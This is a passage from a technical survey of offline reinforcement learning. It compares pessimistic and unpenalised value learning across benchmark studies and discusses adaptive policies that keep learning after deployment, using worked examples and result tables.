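SAC was no better than a random policy on expert data and nearly as good as CQL on random data. Random behaviour covers the possible actions more evenly, so this fits the role that coverage played in the one-step theory. (The scores that the paper gives for SAC and cloning on one robot are identical in the third and fourth rows, which suggests a copying error, but correcting it would probably not change the overall picture.)

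CQL is SAC plus the penalty, so this comparison comes closer than most to isolating the effect of pessimism. However, CQL also used a lower learning rate for the policy, and the SAC scores came from the benchmark's creators. SAC is also not a pure plug-in method, because it normally takes the lower of two value estimates, which *A Tutorial* (2025) lists as a practical form of pessimism.

This milder form did not prevent overestimation on one of the hopping robot's datasets. Kumar and colleagues found that the lower of two estimates exceeded the policy's true value by about 26 trillion, and the lowest of 20 estimates exceeded it by 885,000. CQL's estimate was too low by about 7.

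### Large and varied logs

Unpenalised learning worked much better on a log of an online agent's entire training history. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2020) trained standard methods only on such a log, from the agent DQN on 60 Atari games. These methods outperformed the fully trained DQN agent.

The log was large, and it came from an agent that kept changing its policy and testing its own estimates. Atari games also have at most 18 actions, so a log can include all of them in similar situations. A robot's actions are continuous, so most never appear exactly in any log. This may explain why DDPG failed even with a million varied steps. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when the data came from a single behaviour policy, neither standard methods nor methods designed for offline data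 improved on that policy.

Kumar and colleagues added the CQL penalty to QR-DQN, one of the standard methods, and tested it on small samples of the Atari data. The comparison again nearly isolates the penalty's effect. The table gives game scores.

| Game | 1% of data: QR-DQN | 1% of data: CQL | 10% of data: QR-DQN | 10% of data: CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −13.8 | 19.3 | 15.1 | 18.5 |
| Breakout | 7.9 | 61.1 | 151.2 | 269.3 |
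| Q\*bert | 384 | 14,012 | 7,091 | 13,856 |
| Seaquest | 673 | 779 | 2,985 | 3,674 |
| Asterix | 166 | 592 | 189 | 156 |

With 1% of the data, the penalty helped in every game, and the score in Q\*bert was 36 times as high. With 10%, its relative advantage shrank in three games, stayed about the same in Seaquest and disappeared in Asterix. So the penalty's benefit depends on the amount of data, even when the data come from the same varied source.

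### Good results from wrong rewards

A pessimistic method can score highly without estimating values well. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Cheng (2023) trained offline methods on many benchmark datasets after replacing the rewards with zeros or their negatives. The methods often still learned good and safe policies.

Li and Cheng's explanation combines pessimism with biased data. A pessimistic learner has a reason to stay where the log has data, over the whole task and not just at the next step. Suppose a driving log contains long trips on the road and almost no records from the ditch. If every reward is zero, a plug-in learner with accurate estimates has no preference between the two. A pessimistic learner avoids the ditch because its estimates there are uncertain, and this makes it drive well because the people who collected the data stayed on the road.

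On such datasets, the penalty therefore works partly by keeping the learned policy close to the behaviour policy. This helps when the operators were competent, as in the one-step case, but is a drawback when the reward should change the learner's behaviour. If negating the reward hardly changes the learned policy, the learner is making little use of the reward, so a correct reward that favoured unusual behaviour might also have little effect.

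### Comparisons with equal tuning

Older comparisons often gave some methods more tuning than others. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, compared ten methods on nine datasets under a common procedure. They trained 20 policies per method with settings drawn at random from published ranges, then measured how good a policy one could select after a given number of trial runs. (A strictly offline learner could not make these trial runs, which is what makes tuning a penalty so hard.)

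No method did well on every dataset. The two strongest were ReBRAC, which penalises departures from the logged actions, and IQL, which estimates values without evaluating unlogged actions. MOPO and two other pessimistic methods with learned models did badly on every dataset that did not involve locomotion, and none beat behaviour cloning there. Penalising model uncertainty therefore does not guarantee that a policy will do even as well as the logged behaviour.

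Jackson and colleagues then kept MOPO's learned model but trained the policy with ReBRAC. The combination beat the earlier model-based methods on six datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three. MOPO's weak results were therefore partly due to how it trained its policy. But ReBRAC adds its own penalties and other design changes, so the experiment doesn't show how much any one penalty contributed. Their shared software includes MOPO's penalty as an adjustable setting, so a direct test would be fairly easy. Neither of their two new methods varies that setting alone, however.

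Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, testing ten methods on 114 datasets with about 200 settings for most pairs of method and dataset. CQL ranked last overall on continuous control (robots and navigation) but third of five on Atari. BCQ ranked first on data from scripted controllers but did badly on Atari. To check whether their implementation of CQL was at fault, they ran the original code on most of the continuous-control datasets and got similar results.

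An imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions performed best overall on continuous control. On Atari, behaviour cloning trained only on the highest-scoring logged games came first, and ordinary cloning came second. The Atari logs in this study held only 100,000 states per game, far fewer than Agarwal and colleagues used. So imitation can outperform a pessimistic value estimate on small logs from trained agents. This is similar to the one-step result, where choosing the most-logged action works very well if the behaviour policy usually takes the best action.

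The study provides little evidence on how pessimism compares with the plug-in rule, because none of the ten methods is an unpenalised value learner. It does show that the older rankings are fragile. Omi and colleagues found that the best method on a random subset of 10 to 15 continuous-control datasets, about the size of many earlier benchmarks, differed from the best on the full set about 20 to 25% of the time. Rankings also transferred poorly between data from humans, scripted controllers and trained agents.

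### Experiments that change only the penalty

A direct test removes the penalty and leaves the rest of the method alone. *UNIQ* (2026) does this on four robot datasets.

| Dataset | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium policy | 45.4 | 45.5 |
| Hopper, medium policy | 53.5 | 44.8 |
| Hopper, replayed training data | 13.6 | 59.3 |
| Walker2d, medium policy | 77.5 | 74.7 |
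| Average | 47.5 | 56.1 |

Removing the penalty raised the average, but only because of the third dataset. On the other three, the method averaged 58.8 with the penalty and 55.0 without it. The third dataset has the most varied coverage, so a penalty might well be least useful there. However, each score comes from a single training run, and with the penalty still on, using one value network instead of three raised the score on that dataset from 13.6 to 57.1. The low score may therefore have little to do with pessimism itself. The version without the penalty also kept another mechanism that adjusts how cautious the value estimates are, so it was not a pure plug-in method.

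*Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) tests a different form of caution, which keeps the action its method prefers in each state close to the logged actions. This made little difference on robot locomotion tasks, where the log covers the possibilities well, but it helped on mazes that a simulated four-legged robot must cross, where coverage is poor. The experiment varied only this component and left a second cautious component in place. It can't show that coverage explains the difference between the tasks, because the mazes also give rewards much less often, which makes values harder to learn regardless of coverage.

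A penalty may also help by keeping training stable. *A Tutorial* states that learners often need pessimism when the log covers only some states and actions, but reports that normalising a network's features or periodically resetting it could replace some penalties on value estimates. In the single-state example, the estimates grew because 0.99 × 1.05 exceeds 1. If normalisation lowered the 1.05 to 1.00, the estimates would shrink towards the true value of zero without a penalty. An unpenalised method that diverges is therefore weak evidence against the plug-in rule, because the same rule might do well with a more stable network. Normalisation would not remove the overestimate in the two-step example, which comes from choosing the highest of several noisy estimates.

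## Policies that keep learning after deployment

In the problems so far, the learner chooses a policy from the log and keeps to it. Many systems can change course after deployment. A website's operators soon see whether visitors click on a new layout, and a delivery robot that finds a corridor blocked can turn round. If a policy can drop a bad action, the losses from trying it last only until the results are clear, which makes uncertain actions more attractive.

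Suppose a learner must choose between two actions T times. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second is missing from the log. Its reward is also the same every time, but that reward is 0.8 with probability 1/4 and 0.2 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.35. A learner that must pick one action for all T steps should pick the first, whether or not it penalizes uncertainty.

A learner who can switch has another option, which is to try the unknown action once and then keep the better of the two. If the unknown action pays 0.8, the learner gains 0.3 at every step. If it pays 0.2, the learner loses 0.3 once. Compared with always taking the known action, the expected gain is

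0.25 × 0.3 × T − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.075T − 0.225.

| Steps (T) | Always take the unknown action | Try it once, then keep the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 3 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.5 | 0.53 |
| 100 | −15 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | −150 | 75 |

When rewards are random, one trial is not enough to tell whether an unknown action is better than the known one. Suppose the unknown action gives a reward of 1 with probability either 0.8 or 0.2, and 0 otherwise. A simple rule uses it until failures outnumber successes by two, then returns to the known action permanently. Compared with always using the known action, this rule earns about the same reward when T is 10 and about 6.3 more when T is 100. Noise increases the reward lost while testing the unknown action, but the expected gain still exceeds that loss if the task is long enough.

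The earlier proof in favour of the highest posterior mean does not apply here, because this learner keeps learning.

In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) list four ways a policy trained offline can adapt. It can use its recent history, plan before each action, update its parameters temporarily, or change them permanently through further training. They argue that offline training should prepare a policy to adapt. Heavy pessimism can leave an action with almost no probability, and later training may then never rediscover it.

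### Uncertainty as a hidden state

*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) gives the theoretical argument for such policies. A log usually fits many possible environments, which match on the recorded actions and differ elsewhere. A Bayesian learner weights each environment by its posterior probability and looks for the policy with the highest weighted average reward. This is equivalent to acting in a single environment whose identity is hidden, which is a partially observable Markov decision process.

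The best policy needs only the current state when the environment is known, but when the environment is hidden, it can also use past results as evidence about which environment it is in. After each step, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each possible environment by the probability of what just happened in that environment. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy needs only the current state and these weights.

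One example from Ghosh and colleagues is a corridor with positions from −n to n. The agent starts in the middle and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it finds the exit, which is equally likely to be at either end. An adaptive agent walks to one end and turns back if the exit isn't there, which takes either n or 3n steps, an average of 2n. A fixed policy chooses each move from the current position alone, so it can't take into account whether the agent has already checked one end. Ghosh and colleagues prove that every fixed policy, including one that randomises, takes at least n²/2 steps on average. For n = 10, that is at least 50 steps, compared with 20 for the adaptive agent. A policy that moves left or right at random takes 300 on average. Penalising uncertainty can't close this gap, because it only changes which fixed policy the learner picks.

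APE-V approximates the ideal policy with a set of learned value functions that start with equal weights. After deployment, the algorithm lowers the weights of the functions that predict badly, and the policy follows their weighted average.

Ghosh and colleagues tested APE-V on computer-generated mazes that were not in the training data. After training on 200 mazes, APE-V solved 31% of the new ones, compared with 23% for a pessimistic version and 24% for a version that ignored uncertainty. After training on 1,000 mazes, the figures were 79%, 75% and 75%, a difference no larger than the reported margin of error. On standard robot datasets, the improvement over a pessimistic method was minor. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that those datasets rarely leave several distinct possibilities to choose between. In the robot tests, APE-V also learned its value functions with a pessimistic method, so those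 results show only what adaptation adds to pessimism.

### NEUBAY, a Bayesian method without a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, removes the penalty. Its method, NEUBAY (from "neutral Bayesian"), trains a policy with a memory to do well on average across 100 learned models. This differs from a plain plug-in rule, which fits one model and treats it as true.

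The paper first tests the idea on a two-action problem with 100 steps. The known action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the log contains only this action. The learner fits a set of reward models to the log. Their predictions are close together for the known action but spread out for the other, whose estimated uncertainty is about ten times as large.

With a large enough penalty, the agent takes the known action at every step and averages 0.5, whatever the other action's mean is. The Bayesian agent tries the other action briefly, so it does slightly worse than the penalised agent when that action's mean is below 0.5 and much better when it is above. To give a sense of scale, the simple rule from the start of this section averages about 0.49 per step over 100 steps if the other action's mean is 0.3, and about 0.67 if it is 0.7.

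The Bayesian agent explores because some of its models happen to rate the unseen action above 0.5. The log contains no data on that action, so these estimates depend on how the networks extrapolate. If all the estimates had been low, the agent would have had no reason to try the action.

The paper also proves that a Bayesian policy can beat a pessimistic one by a certain margin. This theorem is weak evidence against pessimism, because the key step in its proof is a lower bound on regret for any policy chosen from the data, pessimistic or not. The two-action experiment and the corridor are clearer evidence.

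#### Why the simulated runs are long

Like MOPO, NEUBAY trains its policy on rollouts simulated by its learned models. It estimates an action's value as the sum of the discounted rewards over H simulated steps, plus gamma^H times the estimated value of the final state. Without a penalty to lower it, that last estimate is often much too high. With gamma = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 in the final state adds 95 to the total after 5 steps, 53 after 64 steps and only 0.6 after 512.

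A model's prediction errors build up from step to step over long runs. NEUBAY controls them by normalising the features inside its networks and by ending a run when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the log. The 75th percentile of its run lengths is typically between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the dataset, whereas earlier methods mostly stopped within 20 steps. When the researchers lowered the cut-off so that runs ended sooner, value estimates rose far above the true returns. At the strictest setting, scores fell to nearly zero on 16 datasets.

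#### Results on 33 datasets

NEUBAY set the best average score yet on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of these improvements were statistically significant. But it scored lower on average than the best pessimistic method in all four groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
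| AntMaze (four-legged robot in a maze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

(For the last two groups, the comparison is with the best method that also uses a learned model.)

The paper sorts the datasets by the quality of the logged behaviour and by coverage. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low quality, 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. This fits the one-step results, in which pessimism did well when the common actions were good and the alternatives were poorly covered.

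A separate test added a penalty to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. The last column shows the results when the policy had neither memory nor a penalty. The averages for Adroit and AntMaze leave out tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero.

| Tasks | No penalty | Small penalty (0.2) | Large penalty (5) | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 80.4 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 59.8 | 42.5 | 66.8 |
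| Adroit | 42.2 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 3.2 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

This is a cleaner test of the penalty than a comparison between different methods, though it favours the version without one, because the researchers had tuned the other settings for that version. The averages also hide large differences. On one dataset from a hopping robot, a well-chosen penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In the paper's tests, no single penalty suited every dataset. The researchers also chose NEUBAY's settings using trial runs in the real environment, which a strictly offline learner could not make.

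Removing NEUBAY's memory made little difference to its performance on locomotion, so adaptation probably explains little of that performance. Averaging over models and using long runs may matter more. Ni and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves with use. They propose adding up rewards over several consecutive episodes while letting the policy remember earlier ones.

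### How many decisions remain

Live results can also help a learner that reapplies one of the simpler rules before each decision. In the running example, the log has 1,000 records of A averaging 0.60 and 10 of B averaging 0.70. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1, the learner adds every new result to the log, and, for simplicity, A's average stays at 0.60.

The pessimistic rule chooses A every time, so it gets no new data on B and B's score never rises. The plug-in rule starts with B and keeps choosing it until B's average falls below A's. The table gives the expected total regret over 1,000 decisions.

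| B's true mean | Plug-in rule | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 31 | 100 |

If B is worse, the plug-in rule drops it after about 13 uses. If B is better, there is about a 32% chance that a run of bad luck makes the rule drop it anyway, and the rule then collects no data that could correct the mistake. So the plug-in rule corrects its overestimates by acting on them but can leave an underestimate in place. An optimistic rule corrects both, because its bonus for rarely tried actions makes it keep trying them.

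Sentenac and colleagues compare the optimistic and pessimistic rules for different numbers of remaining decisions, T. With k actions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the worst-case total regret relative to the best action is about

- T/sqrt(n_min) for the pessimistic rule
- sqrt(k·T) for the optimistic rule, once T is much larger than the log.

The first grows in proportion to T, because the pessimistic rule may settle on a mediocre action and never learn about the alternatives. The second grows more slowly than T, so regret per decision shrinks towards zero.

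The result is different if the standard is the behaviour policy. Suppose all N records concern one action. The pessimistic rule's total shortfall over T decisions is then at most about T/sqrt(N), while the optimistic rule's can be about sqrt(k·T), where k is the number of actions. These are equal when T is about k·N, or 40,000 decisions with 20 actions and 2,000 records, though the omitted constants could change this figure considerably. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid doing worse than it does now therefore has reason to stay pessimistic for much longer than one that wants to find the best action.

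The simulations had 20 actions, ten of them logged 200 times each and ten never logged. In one problem, the logged actions had a mean reward of 0.50 and the others 0.25, and the pessimistic rule did better over both 200 and 2,000 decisions. In the other problem, one unlogged action had a mean reward of 0.75. The pessimistic rule never tried it, so its average reward per decision was 0.25 lower than that action would have given. It still did better over 200 decisions, because the optimistic rule used most of them to try bad actions. Over 2,000 decisions, the optimistic rule did far better.

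Another test used mobile advertising data, and the options were models for choosing which advertisement to show. The log came from one model already in use. When a new model was better than that one, the pessimistic rule did better over 3,000 decisions and the optimistic rule did better over 300,000. When the existing model was the best, the pessimistic rule did better over both. A third approach, committing to the model with the smallest prediction error on held-out data from the log, did badly in every case. It earned only about 78,000 clicks over 300,000 decisions, while the other methods earned more than 125,000. The held-out data covered only advertisements that the existing model had picked, so a model with low error on that data did not necessarily choose well among all advertisements.

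### Mixing optimism and pessimism

Sentenac and colleagues' algorithm, OTO (for "offline to online"), switches between the optimistic and pessimistic rules. It tracks the guaranteed margin by which its rewards exceed a safe benchmark computed from the log. If the margin is positive, OTO takes the optimistic action. Otherwise it takes the pessimistic one, which increases the margin. A tolerance setting controls how easily the margin becomes positive, and at zero OTO is the same as the pessimistic rule.

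OTO's guarantee limits both its shortfall against the behaviour policy and its regret against the best action. These limits are loose for logs of ordinary size. In the simulation with 200 decisions, the limit on shortfall is about 0.44 per decision, while the behaviour policy earns only 0.50. The experimental results are more encouraging, with OTO generally performing between the two rules. In the advertising test, it was close to the better rule for moderate settings. OTO did best when it was given the number of decisions remaining. Without that number, it returned to the pessimistic rule too often in the problem where exploration helped.

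*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes HiP3, a method that postpones the choice between pessimistic and plug-in selection until deployment. HiP3 trains a pool of policies on the logged data. They range from the policy with the highest reward predicted by a learned model to the one that stays where the model is most certain. During deployment, HiP3 selects a policy from the pool at each step based on the current state and continues to train it.

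The paper calls the first of these policies optimistic, but it maximises an estimate without adding a bonus, so it is closer to a plug-in policy. This policy did best when the researchers changed the task's rewards and physics after training, while the most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same. The same pattern appeared in four other settings with different tasks and data. One explanation is that staying close to the logged data helps less when those data come from a different task, though a policy that explores more widely may also collect better data for further training. HiP3 had the highest average score on both the original and the changed tasks.

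### When adaptation is impossible or too risky

All of these gains depend on seeing results in time to act on them. In the first example, a delay of D steps before the learner sees the result of its trial shortens the useful part of the task by D steps. A medical treatment may take years to show its effect. A city chooses where to build a bridge only once, so T is 1. Some systems never observe their rewards in use, and others must keep to a policy that a regulator has approved. For these systems, choosing between the rules is the same one-off problem as in the earlier sections.

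Adaptation also depends on the learner being able to abandon a bad action after a limited loss. Suppose the first use of the unknown action in that example might end the task, as when a robot falls down a staircase. The learner would then lose 0.5 for every remaining step. If this happens with probability q, the expected loss is 0.5·q·T, and the expected gain from trying the action is at most 0.075T. Both grow in proportion to T, so if q is above 0.15, trying the action is a mistake however long the task is.

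Even when exploration does limited harm, that harm can fall unfairly. A hospital that tries an uncertain treatment learns something that helps later patients, but the first patient bears the risk and may get none of the benefit.

The researchers who favour adaptive policies accept that some caution is needed. The NEUBAY paper suggests restoring the penalty where safety is critical, and Ni and colleagues consider moderate pessimism compatible with adaptation, provided the policy can still revise its decisions. A learner could, for example, exclude actions that might do irreversible harm and explore the rest freely. But it would need to identify those actions, and a log with no records of an action may not show whether it is dangerous.
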